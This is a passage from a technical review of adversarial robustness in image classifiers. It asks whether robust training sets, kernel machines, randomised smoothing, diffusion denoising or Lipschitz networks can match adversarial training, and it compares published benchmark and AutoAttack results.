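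Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on the altered images and attacked them with PGD on the ordinary test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of a standard network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
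| Standard, images matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images matched to a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on the robust set gave about half of adversarial training's gain over the 10% baseline at the smaller budget and a fifth at the larger one. Starting from random noise instead of another photograph raised the result at the larger budget to 29.40%. New networks with other architectures showed the same pattern, so the images do not simply encode the weights of the network that produced them.

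A network trained on a robust set was less robust on test images than on its training images. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.33% on the training images, 62.49% on test images altered in the same way and 48.27% on ordinary test images. About half of the drop came from moving to new images, and the other half from moving from altered images to ordinary ones.

Building the robust set still requires adversarial training, because the matching uses an adversarially trained network. The experiment tests whether the images can transfer that network's robustness to another network.

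### The control with a standard model

The control is directly relevant to whether a standard model's features suffice. Its images reproduce the activations of a standard network's last hidden layer, and a new network trained on them classified ordinary images well but had no robustness.

However, the matching step limits what we can conclude from the control. Gradient descent changes whichever pixels bring the activations closer, and in a standard network small, fragile changes are enough. The control images therefore still look mostly like their starting images. Suppose a unit responds both to a dog's shape and to a faint pattern in its fur. Gradient descent can activate the unit by adding the faint pattern to an image of a truck, without adding the dog's shape. Even if the standard network used some robust patterns, the new images may not contain them.

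The control shows that fragile patterns alone can produce most of the last hidden layer's output. Retraining only the last layer is unpromising for the same reason. The control matches all the units at once, so it does not test selecting the robust ones. A closer test would match the images only on units or kernel features that individually withstand an attack.

### How useful are non-robust features?

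Ilyas and colleagues also introduced a test in which new networks learn from images perturbed towards random labels. These networks scored 63.3% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. When each class was instead given one fixed wrong label, the networks scored 43.7%, which robust features cannot explain. Springer and colleagues later adapted this test, as did Lau and colleagues.

Robust features may explain a little of the first score, since new networks still reached 25.2% with random labels when an adversarially trained network guided the perturbations.

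Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-label test on five sets of small medical images. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Networks trained only on non-robust features scored well above chance on all five sets, including 59.24% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on two-class chest X-rays, where chance is 50%.

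On the X-rays, an adversarially trained network scored 83.68% on clean images, only two points more than the network trained on non-robust features. On the tissue slides, clean accuracy was 88.55% with standard training and 76.08% with adversarial training. Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points, but the adversarially trained networks were still 57% to 74% accurate under AutoAttack, while the others fell to almost zero.

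Discarding non-robust features can also help when there is no attacker. Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images with blur, noise, compression and similar damage. Adversarial training raised accuracy on damaged tissue slides from 24.89% to 45.78% and on damaged retinal scans from 27.72% to 60.90%, but did not raise it on damaged chest X-rays. The standard networks were not trained on damaged images, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. All the networks were convolutional and used images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

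Lau and colleagues showed with drone detectors that non-robust features are not always useful. They are clearly useful in these medical tasks, so removing them from the training set has to lower clean accuracy.

### The robust set under AutoAttack

Ilyas and colleagues checked their robust set with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a Carlini–Wagner loss, and the results changed by no more than two points. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested networks trained on the same kind of robust set using AutoAttack, which did not exist when Ilyas and colleagues ran their checks. They also varied the ordinary data augmentation during training.

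| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Without augmentation, the networks did worse under attack than always guessing the same class. With flips and crops, their ℓ2 result was 19.49%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for the same budget, also with augmentation. The AutoAttack evaluation therefore roughly confirms the original ℓ2 result, which was already modest.

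The ℓ∞ accuracy of 12.37% is hardly better than guessing, although 4/255 is only half the usual budget. Part of the reason is that changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.87, whereas the network used to create the robust set was trained against lengths of only up to 0.5.

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, obtained a much worse result from the published robust set. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a small convolutional network trained on it had 63.73% robust accuracy under PGD but 0.47% under AutoAttack. The best of their four architectures had 6.94% under AutoAttack.

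The training procedure probably explains much of the disagreement. Tsilivis and colleagues used no augmentation, trained for up to 2,000 passes through the data and chose the learning rate that gave the highest robust accuracy under PGD. That criterion can favour networks that seem robust only because they are overconfident. Li and colleagues trained for 50 passes. The robust set can thus give some real ℓ2 robustness, but only with a suitable training procedure. Adversarial training attacks the network directly and depends less on the rest of the training procedure.

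Standard training on a robust set gives almost no robustness at the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured 2.0% robust accuracy with this method, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training.

### Encoders trained without labels

Li and colleagues also used the altered images for self-supervised learning, in which a network called an encoder learns from images without labels. One encoder learned to match two versions of the same picture, another to fill in hidden patches, and a third to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output.

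They measured usefulness by dividing the resulting clean accuracy by the accuracy of the same method trained on ordinary images. Across the three self-supervised methods and supervised learning, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. Non-robust features taken from a supervised network are therefore much less useful for other kinds of learning.

The robust set did not make these encoders robust. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the weakest of the four methods had 0.23% robust accuracy. When the activations came from a robust self-supervised network instead of a supervised one, the weakest method had 1.16%. Supervised training did little better in this comparison, with 3.52% and 2.21%, so self-supervision was not the only problem.

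The way the robust set is constructed gives a reason to expect self-supervised learning on it to fail. The fragile patterns left in the set are harmless only because they do not predict the labels. A self-supervised encoder is trained without labels, so it can still use those patterns to match pictures or fill in patches. An attacker can then easily change the encoder's output, which the classifier on top takes as input.

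### Optimising the images directly

Tsilivis and colleagues tried to create a robust training set without an adversarially trained network. Their method, adv-KIP, uses kernel regression, which computes predictions from the training data with an explicit formula. This formula makes it possible to calculate how changing any training image would affect the predictions.

Let $X_S$ and $Y_S$ be the images and labels of the new training set, and $X_T$ and $Y_T$ a sample of ordinary images and their labels. The method minimises the error after an attack $\delta$ on the ordinary images:

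$$\min_{X_S,\,Y_S}\;\big\|\,Y_T-\Theta(X_S,X_T+\delta)^\top\,\Theta(X_S,X_S)^{-1}\,Y_S\big\|_2 .$$

At each step, PGD finds the perturbation $\delta$ that most harms the current kernel predictor. Gradient descent then adjusts the images and labels in the new set so that the predictor does better on the attacked images. The new data completely determine the predictor, so it has no weights that need separate training.

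The first results looked excellent. On MNIST, at a perturbation budget of 0.3, optimising the training images raised the robust accuracy of a fully connected network's kernel from 0.07% to 42.94%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.46% to 97.67%. A convolutional kernel reached 76.62% robust accuracy with only 5,000 images. An earlier version of the method, which optimises the training set without attacks, gave almost no robustness.

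Ordinary networks trained on the sets also appeared robust under PGD, but they failed under AutoAttack. On MNIST, a small convolutional network trained on one of the sets had 97.17% robust accuracy under PGD, slightly more than an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%, compared with 88.77% for adversarial training. The results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were similar.

| Network | Clean, optimised set | PGD, optimised set | AutoAttack, optimised set | AutoAttack, adversarial training |
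|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 72.1% | 67.0% | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| AlexNet | 68.9% | 49.1% | 0.9% | 19.0% |
| VGG-11 | 74.9% | 53.2% | 0.3% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 81.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.4% |

In AutoAttack's separate attacks on the small convolutional network, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 66.33% of predictions correct. PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores left 0.00%, and the random search left 0.03%. The apparent robustness therefore came from overconfidence, as with the rescaled scores described at the start.

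Tsilivis and colleagues found other signs of this overconfidence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes, when the training loss had already reached zero. From then on, the gradients shrank on correctly classified test images, while the loss grew on misclassified ones. In adversarial training, the loss fell on both. The kernel's gradients also shrank while the method optimised the images, so the kernels' high scores are doubtful too.

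Tsilivis and colleagues tried creating the training set with a stronger attack, whose loss ignores the scale of the scores, but the small convolutional network still had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best network had about 2%. Changing the objective to balance clean and robust accuracy helped slightly at most.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, report more success with a finite network in place of the kernel. Their method repeatedly updates the network on the altered images, attacks it on the original images with PGD, and then changes the altered images to reduce the loss under that attack. On CIFAR-10, standard training on the finished dataset gave 59.52% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25.

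Wu and colleagues compare this with 48.20% for the earlier robust set. That number is identical to the original PGD result, so the true advantage under AutoAttack may be larger. Their result is the best evidence that a fixed set can pass on substantial robustness, but the budget is small, and creating the set requires attacking a changing network at every step, as adversarial training does.

### Why removing useful fragile features is not enough

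A robust training set makes fragile features useless for predicting the label, but it does not penalise a network for responding to them. The earlier toy data show why this matters. If we take 50,000 examples, keep the strong coordinate of each, and replace its 10,000 weak coordinates with those of another random example, the weak coordinates no longer contain any information about the label.

Suppose a linear classifier weights each coordinate by its average product with the label. The strong coordinate gets a weight of 0.9. The weak ones should get zero, but the sample is finite, so their weights are typically off by about 0.004. On clean inputs these small errors mostly cancel, and the classifier is about 93% accurate.

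An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08 can make all the errors add up, which lowers the score by about 2.9. That is three times what the strong coordinate contributes, so robust accuracy is close to zero. It would take more than about 600,000 examples for the strong coordinate to outweigh the attack on a typical input. As in the earlier linear model, adversarial training pushes such useless weights towards zero.

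The same effect may explain why flips and crops helped so much in Li and colleagues' test, since more varied images leave fewer accidental correlations for the network to learn. Real robust sets may also be less clean than the toy version. Crawford and colleagues report that these sets still contain useful non-robust features.

Some weaknesses may not come from the data. Crawford and colleagues trained copies of a network from different random starting weights and created adversarial examples that fooled one network but not the copies. When they flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured these images slightly, the attacked network classified about 86% of them correctly again. Ordinary adversarial examples stayed in the same wrong class about 95% of the time. The examples that fooled only one network seem to exploit accidents in its weights, which no one can predict when making a dataset in advance.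 Adversarial training can find such weaknesses because it attacks the network it is training, and adversarially trained networks resisted these examples much better.

A fixed training set can therefore save some of the repeated computation when many networks need modest ℓ2 robustness, because a set that takes a lot of computation to make can be reused for all of them. Making the set has still required adversarial examples, and robustness at the usual ℓ∞ budgets has still required attacking each new network during training.

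## Can other models and methods be robust without adversarial training?

Even if the robust features of standard models are not enough for a robust classifier, adversarial training and other forms of data augmentation may be unnecessary. Alternatives include changing the type of model, processing the input and combining many predictions. A single robust classifier trained without adversarial examples would show that adversarial training is not strictly required, but not that the alternatives are as robust as adversarially trained models at the usual budgets. The theorem by Prach and Lampert limits every learning method equally, so it is not evidence for or against the need for adversarial training.

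### Rounding the pixels

MNIST, the dataset on which selection failed, provides a simple counterexample. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 before giving the image to a standard classifier. This raised the classifier's robust accuracy from 0% to 74.64%.

Rounding works because MNIST images are nearly black and white. About 82% of the pixels are close to 0 and 8% are close to 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly in between. If the cut-off is 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can only change the rounded values of pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, which make up roughly 60 of the 784 pixels in a typical image.

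Rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient attacks can fail even when adversarial examples exist, and the true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured one. However, no attack can flip a pixel that starts farther from the rounding cut-off than the perturbation limit, so at least part of the protection is real.

Rounding would destroy too much information in a photograph. For traffic signs, Eykholt and colleagues instead added a step that extracts the sign's main colour, which prevented more than 90% of attacks that tried to turn a sign into one of a different colour. This step cannot help distinguish two red signs. In both examples, people used their knowledge of the images to choose the robust feature, so the classifier did not have to discover it.

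### Kernel machines with standard training

Yadav and colleagues tested whether some types of model are more robust than others after ordinary training. Their kernel machines predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training images,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_iK(x,x_i),$$

where $\alpha_i$ contains one learned weight per class. The two main kernels were

$$K_{\text{Gauss}}(x,z)=e^{-\|x-z\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad K_{\text{Laplace}}(x,z)=e^{-\|x-z\|_2/\sigma}.$$

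The length scale $\sigma$ determines how quickly the similarity falls with distance. They trained the weights with squared loss (ridge regression), hinge loss (support vector machines) and cross-entropy loss (logistic regression).

Most of the experiments used three datasets of small greyscale images in ten classes: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a version of MNIST). The neural networks were fully connected networks, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and WideResNet-28-10 (a much larger one). For each model, Yadav and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD and one of AutoAttack's improved versions of PGD, and reported the lower accuracy.

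The table shows results for standard training under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Model | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.6% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 0.1% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.1% |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3% | 66.3% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 13.5% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2% | 73.0% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 12.5% |

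On FashionMNIST, the kernel machines were far more robust than the networks. Laplacian ridge regression had almost the same clean accuracy as LeNet, but its robust accuracy was 39 points higher. On KMNIST, both networks were slightly more robust against perturbations of size 8/255, and the kernel machines were more robust only against larger ones.

Gaussian logistic regression was usually the most robust standard-trained model, but it had lower clean accuracy than almost all the others. On FashionMNIST, it scored 87.0% on clean images and 72.3% at 8/255.

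### Did the kernels beat adversarial training?

On KMNIST with test perturbations of 40/255, Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network. But Yadav and colleagues had trained both networks against perturbations of at most 16/255, so the test perturbations were two and a half times as large as any used in training.

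A fair comparison would use networks trained at 40/255 (about 0.16). This seems feasible, since adversarial training worked well for Tsilivis and colleagues' small convolutional network on MNIST with perturbations almost twice as large. The KMNIST result therefore shows that the kernel machine loses accuracy more slowly than networks trained for a smaller attack, but not that standard training of a kernel machine is better than adversarial training of a network.

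The 73.4% itself is also somewhat doubtful and needs careful checking, because it is a single result far above those of similar models. Ridge regression with the same Gaussian kernel kept only 12.5%. For the Gaussian support vector machine, the paper gives 16.2% in its text and 3.9% in one of its tables.

### Checks for hidden weaknesses

Yadav and colleagues also used an attack called SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs. It shifts the image slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares the two losses, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the gradient. If SPSA finds more adversarial examples than PGD, the model's gradients must be misleading.

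The check showed that PGD overstated the robustness of random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel with a finite number of randomly chosen features. On KMNIST at 40/255, one that approximated the Laplacian kernel had 71.2% robust accuracy under PGD but only 8.1% under SPSA. SPSA was weaker than PGD against the other models, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that those models' gradients were not misleading.

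This conclusion may be too strong. SPSA used only 16 random directions per gradient estimate, or 32 for logistic regression, although the images have 784 dimensions. On KMNIST at 40/255, Laplacian ridge regression had 61.4% accuracy under SPSA but 13.5% under PGD. An attack this weak can reveal a problem, but its failure to find one is poor evidence that none exists. In addition, the published comparison for Gaussian logistic regression covers FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, the dataset with the 73.4% result.

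All the attacks used cross-entropy loss, and an overconfident model can withstand such attacks without being robust. Ridge regression fits its scores to fixed targets, so it is less likely to have this problem. Logistic regression can keep increasing its scores during training, so testing it with the full AutoAttack ensemble is particularly important.

### Two classes, and harder images

Yadav and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 45 pairs of classes in each of the three main datasets. At larger budgets, the kernel machines were more robust than the networks on most pairs. The largest difference they quote is for FashionMNIST's T-shirts and bags, where Gaussian logistic regression scored 70.3 points higher than a fully connected network at 20/255. With only two classes, logistic regression also usually had about the same clean accuracy as the networks. Kernel machines therefore seem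 to give up less clean accuracy for robustness when there are fewer classes.

On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, not all ten classes together. They say they limited the study to simpler datasets on which kernel machines are competitive. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five pairs, by at most 4 points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and better under ℓ∞ attacks.

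The smaller gains may arise because these kernels compare images pixel by pixel. With a small length scale, only the nearest training images affect a prediction, so an attacker has to move an image noticeably closer to another class. This works well for centred characters and clothes, but two photographs of cars can differ in almost every pixel, so distance is much less informative about the class. In the experiments, smaller length scales generally made the Laplacian kernel more robust at large budgets, but sometimes lowered its clean accuracy.

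A kernel can also learn which pixel patterns matter. Recursive feature machines repeatedly measure which changes to the input most affect the predictions, and give those directions more weight when the kernel computes distances between inputs. On the ten-class house-number dataset SVHN, this raised a Gaussian kernel's clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%. Learning features for clean accuracy alone often makes neural networks less robust too.

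### Adversarially trained kernels

Adversarial training can be applied to kernel machines as well, although solving the exact problem is difficult. For two classes and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, Yadav and colleagues approximate it by

$$\min_f\;\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i\big(f(x_i)\big)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1+\frac{\mu}{2}\|f\|^2 .$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logistic loss on image $i$, and $\|f\|$ measures how complicated $f$ is under the kernel. To a first approximation, an attacker can change the score by at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$, so the middle term penalises vulnerability without a separate search for adversarial examples.

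On KMNIST, a ten-class version of this method had 88.4% clean accuracy and 77.6% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 32/255. Its accuracy can't be higher at 40/255, where the standard version had 73.4%, so it gained at most about four points at that budget. Training took about 24 hours instead of 30 seconds.

### Why robust kernels do not contradict the selection experiment

Unlike the selection experiment, the kernel study used kernels other than the NTK, tuned their length scales and kept all the features. Its results suggest that standard training can produce a moderately robust model if the kernel suits the data, but they do not show that deleting features from a standard network can produce one.

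The budgets also differ greatly. At 40/255, Laplacian ridge regression had 30.9% accuracy on QMNIST, down from 98.2% on clean images. Selection was tested on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, or about 76/255. The kernel study did not go above 55/255, so it provides little evidence about the conditions under which selection failed.

Two of its results do bear on how to weight kernel features. Ridge regression adds a constant $\mu$ to every eigenvalue before inverting the kernel matrix. In the notation used earlier for kernel features, this gives

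$$f_\mu(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\mu}\,f^{(i)}(x).$$

Like early stopping, this reduces the weight of the features with small eigenvalues the most. On the three greyscale datasets, a large $\mu$ improved robustness against larger attacks but lowered clean accuracy, while smaller values made little difference. There was no consistent benefit on SVHN.

The other result is the large gap between Gaussian ridge and logistic regression on KMNIST. Both use the same type of kernel and differ mainly in how training sets the weights, although their length scales may differ too. If the 73.4% holds under stronger attacks, choosing better weights for the kernel features may improve robustness much more than only choosing which ones to keep.

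### Randomised smoothing

The remaining methods can prove that a prediction withstands every perturbation up to a certain size. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, as *LiST* (2026) notes.

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The smoothed classifier is

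$$h(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the noise. An ordinary network would misclassify many noisy copies, so training usually includes noisy images as well. This is data augmentation, but the noise is random and does not depend on the network's weaknesses.

Suppose that the two most likely classes have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ under the noise. A perturbation $\delta$ only moves the centre of the noise. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds of noisy images overlap almost completely, so the votes cannot change much. With $F$ the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the worst possible perturbation lowers $p_1$ to $F(F^{-1}(p_1)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ and raises $p_2$ to $F(F^{-1}(p_2)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The leading class stays ahead as long as $\|\delta\|_2$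 is below

$$r=\frac\sigma2\Big(F^{-1}(p_1)-F^{-1}(p_2)\Big).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and probabilities of 99% and 1%, the radius is 0.58. Doubling $\sigma$ would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but they usually change. If they became 80% and 10%, the radius would shrink to 0.53.

In practice, one estimates the probabilities from a sample of votes, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error probability of 0.1%. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, this shows only that $p_1$ is at least about 99.93%, which limits the provable radius to about $3.2\sigma$, or 0.8 when $\sigma=0.25$. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy at small radii. The paper varies the noise level between images and reports strong results at both small and large radii.

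The robustness here comes from the noise and the vote, so adversarial training is not necessary, but it can still help. In the CIFAR-10 comparison from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), a smoothed classifier trained on adversarial examples had the best certified accuracy at radii below 0.5. At larger radii, methods that also remove the noise before classifying lost accuracy more slowly.

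### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Because it has learned to remove different amounts of noise, one can also place it in front of an ordinary classifier. Carlini and others used this idea for randomised smoothing in 2023. The procedure for each vote is as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image.
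2. Find the step of the diffusion process with the same proportion of noise, and rescale the image to match.
3. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify this estimate.

The votes then give a radius by the formula above, which holds for any classifier $f$, including one with a denoiser inside it.

On ImageNet, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines a pretrained diffusion model with a pretrained BEiT classifier that has 88.6% clean accuracy on its own. The classifier does not need adversarial training and keeps both its robust and non-robust features. Random noise hides the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model then replaces the noisy image with a plausible natural one. Standard features can therefore support a robust classifier if another component filters the input first.

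This answers a different question from the selection experiment, because much of the knowledge comes from the diffusion model. The ImageNet denoiser used in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* has 552 million parameters, compared with 305 million for the classifier. The denoiser learned without class labels, so it contributes knowledge of what images normally look like.

The main disadvantages are the computation and the denoiser's remaining errors. Each of the thousands of votes requires running both models. If the denoiser removes a detail that identifies the object or invents a misleading one, the classifier cannot correct the error. Combining five denoised versions of each noisy image, instead of using only one, raised certified accuracy in the ImageNet tests but lowered clean accuracy.

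### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network restricts the model itself. In the 1-Lipschitz networks mentioned earlier, the list of class scores $g(x)$ never moves further than the input:

$$\|g(x)-g(z)\|_2\le\|x-z\|_2\quad\text{for all } x,z.$$

If every layer has this property, so does the whole network. The network classifies by the highest score, and a prediction withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to ε if

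$$g_y(x)-\max_{c\ne y}g_c(x)>\sqrt2\,\varepsilon .$$

The factor is $\sqrt2$ because the worst perturbation lowers the correct class's score and raises another class's score by the same amount. If each score changes by $a$, the output moves by $\sqrt2\,a$, which cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. The lead shrinks by $2a$, which is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. At the common CIFAR-10 perturbation size of $\varepsilon = 36/255$, a lead of 0.2 is just enough.

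These networks need no attacks or added noise. Ordinary training finds the weights, usually with a loss that rewards a larger lead, and the architecture prevents the network from amplifying small differences between images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, points out that the certificate takes only one pass through the network; randomised smoothing needs thousands. Overconfidence cannot inflate the certificate, because multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies both the lead and the network's Lipschitz constant by the same amount.

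The restriction makes it hard to reach high accuracy, as the earlier figure of 78.1% for CIFAR-10 shows. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results so far for this type of model on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet. Its layers use matrices that rotate their input without stretching it, and the training updates preserve this property. On the full ImageNet, its networks with one to two billion parameters improved certified accuracy at a budget of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models.

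These ℓ2 guarantees cover much smaller ℓ∞ changes than the usual ℓ∞ budgets allow. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 6.1, so an ℓ2 certificate of 1 guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.7/255. On CIFAR-10, a certificate of 36/255 covers about the same ℓ∞ change, less than a tenth of the usual 8/255. A network may withstand larger attacks than its certificate guarantees.

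### Current benchmark results

Adversarially trained models have the best published results at the standard ℓ∞ budgets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 such models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The table gives averages for each benchmark and compares their clean accuracy with that of the same or a similar architecture after standard training.

| Benchmark | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
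|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 is MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network. It has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' model. A standard-trained WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's analysis date from 2024, so the leading result in it had not been beaten for about two years. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models averaged 77.9% clean accuracy, 13 points below the best standard model.

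Extra training data also contributed to this progress. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an earlier copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, in which the two best models of 2023 had 71.07% and 70.69% robust accuracy. Both combined adversarial training with 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the original training set. This fits Prach and Lampert's finding that robust accuracy depends heavily on the amount of data.

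The leaderboard's rules exclude classifiers that have zero gradients or make random predictions, so pixel rounding and randomised smoothing are ineligible. Lipschitz networks are at a disadvantage because researchers usually design them for small ℓ2 budgets. Still, none of the methods above has shown robustness close to 75% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 without adversarial training.
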